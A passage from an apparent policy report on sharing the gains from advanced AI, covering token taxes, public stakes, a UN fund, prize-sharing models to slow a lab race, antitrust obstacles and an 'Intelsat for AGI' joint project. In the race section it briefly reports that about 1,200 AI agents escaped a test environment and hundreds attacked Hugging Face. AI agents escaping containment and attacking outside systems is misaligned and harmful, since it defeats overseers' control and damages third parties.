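| Windfall clause | A fund or trust named in the contract | Potentially people everywhere | Yes, after any tax at home |
| Token tax | The government of the user's country | That government and its citizens | Yes, in proportion to use abroad |
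| US public wealth fund | The US government | Americans | No |
| Ownership stakes for data contributors | Bodies that bargain for rights holders | People whose work trained the models | Only if foreign contributors can join |
| Global Fund for AI | The UN, from voluntary donors | Developing countries | Yes |

A token tax is a charge on tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Irwin and colleagues would add it to the price at the point of sale. With a 10% tax, the sale of $1 worth of tokens would raise 10 cents for the government of the country where the customer is. Argentina could therefore collect the tax from an American developer that has no office there. A company cannot move its customers as easily as it can move its profits to Ireland or its data centre to Iceland.

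Their case for taxing AI starts from the fact that governments raise most of their revenue by taxing work. They borrow a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP: (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)). α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to tax. With ε set at 1, a rise in α from 0.4 to 0.8 cuts the maximum from 37.5% of GDP to about 17%. A country that lost this much revenue to foreign-owned AI would need something else to tax.

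A tax on chatbot spending might not raise much. If a million people in a country each spent $240 a year on a chatbot, a 10% tax would raise $24 million. The countries that use AI least, which are mostly the poorest, would collect the least. Companies might also pass the tax on to their customers, which Irwin and colleagues admit could price out people who can barely afford the service.

They would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. This is standard advice for a consumption tax, but it works against their other aim of removing the tax advantage that software has over workers. For example, a bank that replaced its clerks with AI agents would pay no token tax on the agents.

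The tax would also be difficult to collect. A company could report fewer tokens than it sold, secretly switch customers to a cheaper model, or leave out the hidden tokens a model uses to reason. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to keep independent counts. If those failed, tax officials would charge a standard amount for each type of model, as Norway does with oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the developer's systems. The first two methods still need research, so for now a government would have to start with audits, which developers will resist most. A small country would also need records from a foreign cloud company that it may have no power to inspect.

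Firms that run open-weight models on their own machines would avoid a token tax entirely, because they buy no tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest tracking advanced chips through an international registry, but that would let outsiders see more of a country's computing than many governments would like.

A token tax could also provoke American retaliation. The US threatened tariffs when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues recommend that willing countries act together, and point out that the EU passed its data protection and AI laws despite American opposition. But the EU has leverage because American companies cannot easily give up its market. Most countries outside the AI race lack that leverage, so they could probably adopt a token tax only if a larger bloc went first or let them join.

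### Stakes for the public and for data contributors

Owning part of an AI company is another way to share in its profits without waiting for a windfall. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. The bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, and put half the equity of OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers into a fund that would pay every American a dividend. In spring 2026, OpenAI published a paper that called for a public wealth fund with initial money from AI companies.

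Half of a company worth $1 trillion is about $1,470 for each of some 340 million Americans. If the shares paid a 2% dividend, each would receive about $29 a year, so the early payments would be small even under this very aggressive plan. People in other countries would get nothing, although people all over the world wrote the text that trained the models. Participants in the discussion behind RadicalxChange's essay raised this mismatch, and nobody seems to have solved it. The bill would also face a legal fight. O'Keefe and colleagues noted in 2020 that if the US government acquired shares in AI companies, a court might treat this as a taking of property and order compensation.

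RadicalxChange opposes giving shares to individuals outright. Russia gave citizens shares in state enterprises in the 1990s, and well-placed people soon bought them cheaply. A collective fund avoids this problem, but whoever controls the fund can abuse it, and citizens who live partly on AI dividends may be slower to object to how companies use AI.

A more unusual design is "partial common ownership". A developer would name a price for its most capable model, pay a regular fee based on that price, and have to sell the model to the government at that price if asked. Suppose the model is worth $100 billion and the annual fee is 5%. A developer that declares the full value pays $5 billion a year. One that declares $40 billion pays only $2 billion, but the government could then buy the model for $40 billion. Taiwan ran a system like this for land from 1954 to 1977. The threat of purchase deters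 underpricing only if the government can raise $40 billion at short notice, so a small state could hardly use the system even if a developer were based there. RadicalxChange proposes holding models in a public trust and licensing them on similar terms, so that they move to better operators. It admits that the highest bidder for a licence may be the company that extracts the most money from the public, so it wants democratic limits on permitted uses.

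Its other idea, data equity, is to give shares in a model to the people whose work trained it. In 2021 an internal memo at Anthropic suggested paying data producers a fraction of a model's profits, and notes in the margin show that Amodei took the idea seriously. The memo became public as an exhibit in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit against the company. According to RadicalxChange, no AI company has built such a scheme or publicly proposed one. A developer that paid for data would be at a disadvantage against rivals that took it for free, and antitrust law discourages writers and artists from bargaining as a group.

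RadicalxChange wants a legal exemption to let them do so, like the one American farm cooperatives have had since 1922. It also argues that it is possible to price so much data. Developers already measure how performance improves as they add data, which can be used to estimate what all the data is worth. They also know how much of each kind they used, which can be used to divide the total among groups of contributors.

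Payment by data contribution would disadvantage outsiders because it would go overwhelmingly to people who write in English. Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026) cites a Gates Foundation finding that over 90% of the data used to train early large language models came from English-language sources. Yoruba speakers might do better later, since good data in their language is scarce and could improve a model more, but they would start with almost no shares.

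Public stakes in AI may be most practical in the middle powers. RadicalxChange notes that several of them are building AI with public money, so taxpayers there are already investors. France or the UAE could keep a public stake in whatever it funds without US approval. The stake's value would depend on the value of the national developer, which may be low if American and Chinese models are better.

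### Paying before the profits arrive

The Collective Intelligence Project would rather prevent extreme inequality than tax it afterwards, an approach it calls predistribution. Its suggestions include shared computing power, support for open-source AI, internet access, and interfaces in more languages before a new model comes out. It also favours tools that make workers more capable over tools that replace them. It describes the list as a starting point and does not say who should pay or how much.

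The UN's proposed Global Fund for AI is the closest to an international version. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI skills and infrastructure, with an emphasis on private and philanthropic money, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. In his July 2025 report, he aimed for every country to reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*.

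At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion, according to UN India, to pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and what he called inclusive ecosystems in developing countries. He described it as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. It is also a little over 1% of the $258.7 billion in venture capital that went into AI in 2025, according to OECD figures reported by Khaleej Times. If the 118 countries absent from the major AI governance forums split the money evenly, each would get a one-time sum of about $25 million. That could train many engineers or rent a modest amount of computing power, but it would not be enough to build a frontier model.

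The fund is still a proposal. In July, WAM reported Guterres saying he would soon present recommendations for it. On 23 November he told a summit in Barbados that he had proposed such a fund, and that a related UN-backed network for building AI skills had grown to 27 centres (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's closing text urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, and that participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power.

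Because contributions would be voluntary, donors could decline or give only to projects they liked. The US government may well decline. In September President Trump told the General Assembly that the US "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He was talking about control rather than money, and American companies and foundations could still contribute. But the fund's main advocate, Guterres, leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), and his successor will have to decide whether to keep asking for the $3 billion.

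## Sharing the prize between rivals to slow a race

Pledges, taxes and funds would send money to people who have no part in building advanced AI. A developer could also promise part of its gains to its closest rivals, to make the race safer rather than to make the world fairer. The argument has three steps:

1. Developers cut corners on safety because losing the race would cost them a great deal.
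2. A guaranteed share of the winner's gains makes losing less costly.
3. So a guaranteed share makes developers more careful.

There is reasonable evidence that rivalry puts pressure on safety. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, quotes two safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024. Jan Leike, who had led its work on aligning advanced systems, said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". The other warned that even if a lab wants to be responsible, rivals can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to speed up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the US and China would also divert resources from safety research and make both sides more secretive.

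But developers sometimes slow down without a promised share of the prize. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, OpenAI then paused part of its training and temporarily stopped work on its next model. Fear of an accident can outweigh fear of losing the race, so the effect of sharing the prize depends on the strength of each.

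### Two labs and a prize of 100

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves nothing for anyone, and otherwise each lab is equally likely to win. Each lab therefore expects 0.9 × 50 = 45. If one lab races while the other stays careful, the chance of disaster rises to 30%, but the racing lab has a 70% chance of winning if there is no disaster, so it expects 0.7 × 70 = 49. The racing lab's expected winnings rise by 4, while the two labs' combined expected winnings fall from 90 to 70.

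Now suppose the winner must give the loser a share *s* of the prize. Two careful labs still expect 45 each, because each is as likely to give the share as to receive it. A lab that races alone expects 0.7 × [70(1 − *s*) + 30*s*], or 49 − 28*s*. This falls below 45 once *s* exceeds about 14%.

A lab might also worry that its rival is already racing. If two racing labs face a 50% chance of disaster, each expects 25. Without a shared prize, a lab that stays careful while its rival races expects only 21, so it races too, and each lab expects 25 instead of the 45 it could expect if both were careful. With a shared prize, the careful lab expects 21 + 28*s*, which passes 25 when *s* reaches the same 14%. Above that level, a lab does better by being careful whatever its rival does.

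Such a small share is enough only because racing is so dangerous in this example. If racing alone raised the chance of disaster to just 20%, the share would have to exceed 34%. If racing added no danger, it would have to exceed 50%. The required share depends on how risky the labs believe racing is, so a lab that dismisses the risk would have to be promised a far larger share than one that takes it seriously.

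The result is very different if the winner gives the share to outsiders and neither lab values the gift.

| Who receives the share | Size of share | A lab's expected gain if both are careful | Its expected gain if it races alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 45 | 49 | Race |
| The losing lab | 20% | 45 | 43.4 | Be careful |
| Outsiders | 20% | 36 | 39.2 | Race |
| Outsiders | 90% | 4.5 | 4.9 | Race |

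Giving outsiders a share of the prize shrinks the gain from racing and the gain from being careful in the same proportion, so racing remains worthwhile at any share below 100%. Even a very generous gift to the rest of the world could therefore leave the race as fierce as before. Conversely, a deal can calm two rivals while giving everyone else none of the prize. Outsiders would still benefit from the lower risk of disaster, but they would have no claim on the wealth.

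This changes if the labs care about what the gift does. Suppose the winner gives away half the prize and both labs value each dollar given away at more than 20 cents. Racing is then no longer worthwhile, because the gift is made whichever lab wins, but a disaster would prevent it. If the winner gives away only a fifth, the labs would have to value each dollar at more than 80 cents for racing to stop being worthwhile.

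### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work on this question starts from. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster destroys the prize for everyone. "Enmity", also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team considers a rival's victory as good as its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

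If the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. To draw level, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety level to 0.2, leaving a 20% chance of winning without disaster. Accepting defeat is worth the same, because it gives the runner-up a 40% chance of an outcome it values half as much as winning. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the runner-up would overtake it.

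Halving enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. A shared prize would have this effect because it narrows the gap between winning and losing.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to this model. The winner gives a fraction *τ* of its prize to good causes, and *d* measures how much the firms dislike that use of the money, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τd*). If the firms place no value on the gift, *d* is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and safety does not change, which generalizes the result from the example of the two labs.

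If the firms do value the gift, they may have good reason to sign. Bova and colleagues found that two firms in a moderately dangerous race would both gain by pledging the entire windfall, as long as *d* was no higher than about 0.4. The firms would give up a great deal of money in return for a much better chance of there being a windfall at all. They become more willing to sign as the race becomes more dangerous, for example because more firms join it.

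Firms could also sign late, after they know who is ahead. If *d* is 0.4, a leader with a safety level of 0.4 could reach full safety by pledging about 71% of its prize, and its expected gain would rise from 0.4 to 0.71. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms that signed early would seldom want to leave once they learned their position. But a leader already far enough ahead to choose full safety gains nothing by signing late. The clause appeals most to a leader with a rival close behind.

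The pledges in these results are much larger than the roughly 10% of profit that a company earning 2% of world output would owe under O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative rates. A 10% pledge in the same example would raise the leader's safety only from 0.40 to 0.43, so a clause like theirs could pay for many hospitals but hardly slow the race.

Bova and colleagues would also make the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. No firm then risks paying while its rivals keep everything, but any single developer can block the deal. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed and DeepSeek refused, none of them would owe anything. Bova and colleagues also assume in their model that the winner pays.

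### Does a greater danger slow the race?

In the windfall-clause model, a more dangerous race makes firms more willing to make a deal. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion about what rivals do without a deal. In its model, two states can each deploy AGI at a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is aligned, and the first state to deploy gets most of its value *V* while the other gets a share *S*. If the system is misaligned, both states suffer a loss *D*, whichever of them deployed it.

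Each state deploys as soon as leading is better than following. The expected loss from disaster is the same in both cases, so it cancels out of the comparison. A state therefore deploys once *V* reaches *I* / [*π*(1 − 2*S*)], a threshold that does not depend on *D*.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the chance of success is 80%, a disaster would make each side lose 100, and the loser of the race gets nothing. A state will deploy once AGI is worth 12.5, but the leader breaks even only if it is worth 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 20, for example, the leader expects to lose 14 but deploys anyway because the follower expects to lose 20. A disaster ten times as bad would not delay deployment. It would widen the region by raising the break-even value to 262.5.

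Sharing the prize can close the region. With these numbers, a 40% share for the loser would delay deployment until AGI was worth 62.5, the point where the two states together break even. If they split the prize equally, neither would have reason to deploy first just to beat the other, however much AGI was worth. Each would rather let the other pay for deployment and then collect half. This could delay deployment for a long time, which Tan accepts as a buffer because the world could make up lost growth later but could not recover from global ruin.

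Tan's measure of social welfare includes only the two rivals. If it also counted the damage a disaster would do to the other 190 or so countries, AGI would have to be worth more before anyone should deploy it. The required share would also move closer to half, but all of it would still go to the losing rival.

The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one state holds back, the other will deploy at that moment with the same risk. In the example of the two labs, staying careful lowers the risk, so danger is a reason not to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. They race when the hazard is low. When it is high, they can sustain a slower pace but not a race. In between, either outcome is stable. Two firms in that middle range might not need to share anything, because each would slow down if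 it could be sure the other would.

Tan predicts that even a serious accident short of a global catastrophe would not slow the race. The months after the Hugging Face attack are a partial test of this prediction. OpenAI paused some of its work, and in September the heads of several leading labs publicly backed a slower pace. That fits better with models where danger has some effect on the race, though statements of support are easy to make and OpenAI's pause was temporary.

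These models also differ on how much rivals should know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information increases the risk. Tan expects reliable inspections to slow a race while both sides are far from AGI, but to speed it up once one side learns that the other is nearly there, unless they have also agreed to share the prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a developer needs to know whether its rival is keeping an agreement, but may take more risks if it also learns that the rival is close behind.

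### Motives that money does not change

A guaranteed share makes losing less bad only to the extent that the loser cares about the prize. Some developers say they want to be first because they would be more careful than their rivals. Tan gives Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as examples, and calls this added motive to win the "saviour premium". It equals the harm from a disaster multiplied by the difference a developer sees between its own chance of success and its rival's.

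Suppose each of two developers puts its own chance of avoiding disaster at 80% and the other's at 70%. With a disaster cost of 100, the premium is 10, enough to cover the whole cost of deployment in the earlier example. Tan derives this only for a winner-take-all race, but each developer still prefers to go first if the same equations include an equal split of the prize. Money does not help much here because each believes it is protecting the world from the other. Joint safety testing might do more if it showed them that their methods were about equally safe.

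Governments have a further reason to fear losing, because in Tan's model the losing state gives up its military and political independence as well as the profits. Justen doubts that money would be enough to make China hold back. The argument for sharing the prize is therefore more convincing for companies, which compete largely for money, than for states.

Tan's other remedy is to make unsafe deployment more expensive. A developer would deposit a large sum before deployment and lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. Because only the developer that deploys can lose the deposit, this cost does not cancel out. Closing the gap completely would require a deposit twice the cost of the disaster, which is impossible if the disaster is global ruin. A smaller deposit would still give a developer some reason to wait.

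### Sharing technology to keep a rival out

A leader can also share technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states that build up AI knowledge. At some unknown point, a further discovery produces transformative AI, which benefits the first state to reach it and harms the other. Research also causes occasional accidents that hurt both. In the bargain, the laggard stops its own research, and the leader passes on an older discovery each time it makes a new one. If either state breaks the deal, both resume racing, unless the laggard is so far behind that it drops out.

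Whether rivals can agree to a deal often depends on how far apart they are. In one of Stafford and Trager's worked cases, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. When the laggard is two discoveries behind, both sides accept the deal. With a gap of three or more, the leader would rather keep its knowledge because the laggard poses little threat. Greater harm from losing can make a deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager made losing less harmful in the same case, the leader was no longer willing to share at any gap.

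Cash works in some cases where technology does not, but the laggard can't count on the leader to keep paying. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out and keeps its discoveries to itself, the gap grows until the laggard is too far behind to race, and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal at the start. Regular transfers of technology keep the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader cheats.

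Stafford and Trager compare this bargain with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The US and the Soviet Union first wanted a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Other countries objected, including several that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers then added articles that promised help with civilian nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons, while about 40 could develop them. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that security guarantees from allies also played a part.

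The nuclear record also shows how sharing technology can raise the risk. Some studies cited by Stafford and Trager found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons and eventually get them. One of those studies also found that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Enforceable conditions on the help may therefore matter a great deal, although countries that never wanted a bomb were probably more willing to sign.

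The race models show the same danger. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a gift of technology that cut the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.1 would halve the leader's safety, from 0.4 to 0.2. A gift could also bring in a new competitor. In the moderately dangerous race that Bova and colleagues use as their standard case, with enmity at 0.5, the average risk of disaster is about 23% with two teams, 32% with three and 45% with five.

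Sharing safety methods has the opposite effect. If shared methods halved what each team in the two-team race must give up for a given level of safety, the average risk would fall from 23% to about 12%. In practice the two kinds of knowledge can be hard to separate, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

Most outsiders could expect little from this kind of technology bargain. The leader shares because the laggard might otherwise catch up or cause accidents that hurt them both. China can pose that threat, and perhaps France can, but a leader concerned only with the race would have no reason to offer anything to Malawi, which cannot.

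### Antitrust limits on deals between companies

American companies cannot freely agree to race more slowly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead considers a coordinated pause one of the hardest cases. It may be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could easily see it as an agreement to restrict output, which is close to the core of what the law forbids.

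A court may strike down such an agreement even if its motive is good. Holland & Knight cite *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. They think a court would treat companies much more favorably if they invested jointly in safety research but each set their own timetables.

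OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead notes that OpenAI could probably stop competing unilaterally without breaking the law. But the other project would presumably have to agree to the assistance, and a court might then treat the whole arrangement as a deal between competitors to limit production.

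On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, welcomed it the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They also cite a July statement by senior employees of several labs about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

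The subscribers do not object to each company slowing down on its own. They also do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The hard part will be proving that there was an agreement, because four executives who praise the same idea in public on the same day have not necessarily promised each other anything.

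Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

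Antitrust enforcers were unenthusiastic about an exemption for AI companies. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He suspects that the leading companies want protection from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, offered to meet any lab with a concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he said in mid-September that none had asked. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

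Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One pointed to industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The government set a precedent for such guidance in 2014, when it stated that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. A similar statement on AI could cover dangerous flaws in models, but not necessarily an agreement about how fast to build them. It also wouldn't stop private lawsuits like the one in California, although a judge might find it persuasive.

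Felstead would go further. A 1984 law gives joint research ventures some protection, including lower damages if they lose in court, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. He suggests Congress could allow such restrictions if they respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are subject to review.

An agreement to share profits would probably face the same objections as a pause, because it slows a race by weakening each company's incentive to beat the others, which antitrust law exists to protect. A pledge to give money to outsiders should be easier to defend because it leaves that incentive intact, but this also means it would do little to slow the companies unless they valued the gift. More broadly, antitrust enforcers generally want more competitors in a market, but in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each additional team makes disaster more likely.

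An American exemption would not bring in Chinese developers either. Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate first, and he also wrote in his essay that he wanted to slow China's progress. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that China Daily, a state newspaper, called the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". A larger American lead might give American labs more time to work on safety, but it would offer China no share of the prize and so no new reason to slow down.

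## Sharing control of a joint AI project

Developers would have little reason to race if they were all working on the same system, so several researchers have proposed a joint project whose members would share the cost, the profits and some of the decisions. The most detailed plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very powerful AI. Forethought calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

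### The original Intelsat

The US could have built that network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how Congress committed the country to an international system in 1962, before the government had consulted other countries. The US wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and a network that reached poor countries would provide one. The likely alternative was a monopoly run by the telephone company AT&T, which would have served mainly rich countries. In August 1964 the US, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Intelsat launched its first satellite the following April and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

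Votes depended on how much each member was likely to use the system. The US began with 60.1% of the votes, and the agreements guaranteed it at least 50.5% however many countries joined. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5%. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so with their support the US could then go ahead without any European votes. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

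The US obtained these terms by promising to renegotiate them. The permanent agreements took effect in February 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%, however much of the network the US used. The American company that had managed the system also gave up that role by 1979. Everyone had expected the US to lose influence as its technological lead shrank. The leader in AGI might instead expect its lead to grow, since AI can speed up AI research. As Forethought acknowledges, the US might then be much less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control.

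Intelsat brought poor countries a benefit they could not have negotiated alone. It was not allowed to charge some countries more than others, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, they fell in poor ones too. But this gave rich countries less reason to support the system, and after the Cold War the US cared less about winning over the developing world. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

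### The plan for AGI

Intelsat for AGI would have nine founding countries. Five are the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. Forethought assumes the US would refuse to have China as a founder, but China could buy in later. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but is left out to make China more likely to join.

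The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build its systems, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project unless the project gave permission. The aim is a temporary monopoly with a lead so large that the project could pause for months at a critical point. Larger training runs would probably also bring AGI sooner, which the plan's author accepts in exchange for more control over its development.

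| Who holds the shares | Share of equity | Do they pay? | Do they vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | No | Unclear, and no seat on the board |
| Later buyers | 23% | Yes | Countries do, companies and individuals do not |

The US could carry on alone, but it might accept limits in return for allies' money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. A single training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. If the US refused, the Netherlands could threaten to withhold ASML's machines or sell them to China. Forethought admits that many such threats look far-fetched today, but thinks governments might behave very differently if they believed AGI was close. The threats also might not need to be very credible, since the US would give up so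 little by accepting the limits.

The author concedes that the plan's details are "almost certainly off-base" and that the choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's people, and does not currently plan to take the work further. The arrangement would be temporary. As with the original Intelsat, the members would agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

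### Who could outvote whom

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the US, with 52% of the vote, could pass or block any of them on its own.

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. They include which company builds the AGI, what values the developers train into it, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. The nine founders together have 67%, just enough to pass any decision they all support. Even if China bought the entire 23% and every country in good standing voted with it, they would have 33%, a third of a percentage point too little to block a decision. But the founders would need every founder's vote. If the eight smaller ones divided their 15% equally, each would have about 1.9%, and losing one would leave the rest with 65.1%.

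The main text of the proposal adds a second test, that two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) must agree, but the draft treaty leaves it out. This test lets any four founders, however small, block a major decision. Under the draft treaty, the US could pass one without the support of any other founder if later buyers supplied another 14.7% of the votes, which China alone could do.

Shares held by companies carry no votes, which could strengthen the US further. If the project counts only voting shares and companies buy the entire 23%, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, enough to pass even major decisions alone under the draft treaty. The same would be true before the project sold any of the 23%. This is probably an oversight, but the other founders would want to correct it before signing.

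The list of major decisions also omits the price of access, so the US could apparently decide alone what everyone else pays to use the models.

### What outsiders would receive

Countries in good standing would share 10% of the equity for free. Half of that stake would go to them in equal amounts and half in proportion to population. If about 190 countries qualified, each would receive 0.026% of the equity plus its population share of the other 5%. India would get about 0.9% in total, and a country of 20 million people about 0.04%.

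If the project made $1 trillion a year and paid it all out, India would receive about $9 billion, or $6 per person. The country of 20 million would receive about $385 million, or $19 per person, because the equal amounts are worth more per person in small countries. The US would receive $520 billion, about $1,500 per person, but it would have paid for its shares. Since the free shares raise no money, the paying members would cover the whole cost and receive 90% of the profits. The US would pay about 58% of the cost and receive 52% of the profits.

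The free shares are generous compared with O'Keefe and colleagues' windfall clause. On a profit of $1 trillion in a $100 trillion world economy, the shares would yield $100 billion, while the clause's illustrative rates would yield $9 billion. The shares would also pay outsiders from the first dollar of distributed profit.

Outside countries would have very little say in the project. Only countries that supply more than 1% of the investment could sit on the board. In a $1 trillion project, a seat would cost over $10 billion, and outsiders' free shares would not count towards it because they invested nothing to get them. Outsiders would also receive cheap but restricted API access, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. In return, they would have to agree not to train frontier models without permission and not to attack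 members, and the members would decide whether they had complied. In Justen's terms, this is benefit-sharing for outsiders, while the founders share power with each other.

### Shares that anyone can buy

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes a model much closer to the way companies build AI now. People, companies and governments anywhere could buy shares in one or more AGI companies, including people and governments in countries that are rivals of the host. Bostrom thinks existing property law may be more robust than a new treaty organisation, and that influential people would defend a company they partly owned. If China held a large stake, it might also feel less need to race or sabotage the project, though Bostrom doesn't expect this to make China give up its own AI efforts.

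The right to buy shares is worth little to people with no savings. Bostrom compares ownership schemes using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Global wealth scores about 0.89 and share ownership perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A project that belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else would score 0.96. Open investment would therefore be slightly less unequal than nationalisation by the US, though both would be very unequal. If each government's stake counts as belonging equally to its people, the equity in Intelsat for AGI would score roughly 0.6 if the remaining 23% were spread evenly over the rest of the world, and 0.85 if a few billionaires bought it. Bostrom argues that powerful states may never agree to more equal schemes. Charities and governments could also buy shares on behalf of the poor.

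Bostrom would allow different classes of shares, for example with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the first class. The second and third might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept common AI rules, with most of the third going to founders and other key parties. Suppose a company has 900 million shares of the first class, 99 million of the second and 1 million of the third. The first class would receive 90% of the profits but have 31% of the votes, while the third would receive 0.1% of the profits and have 35% of the votes.

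A recent stock market listing shows how far real companies separate profit from control. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) finished selling 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, or at least 7% of average annual income in a low-income country. The price valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At that valuation, a 0.9% stake, the share India would get free in Intelsat for AGI, would have cost about $14 billion.

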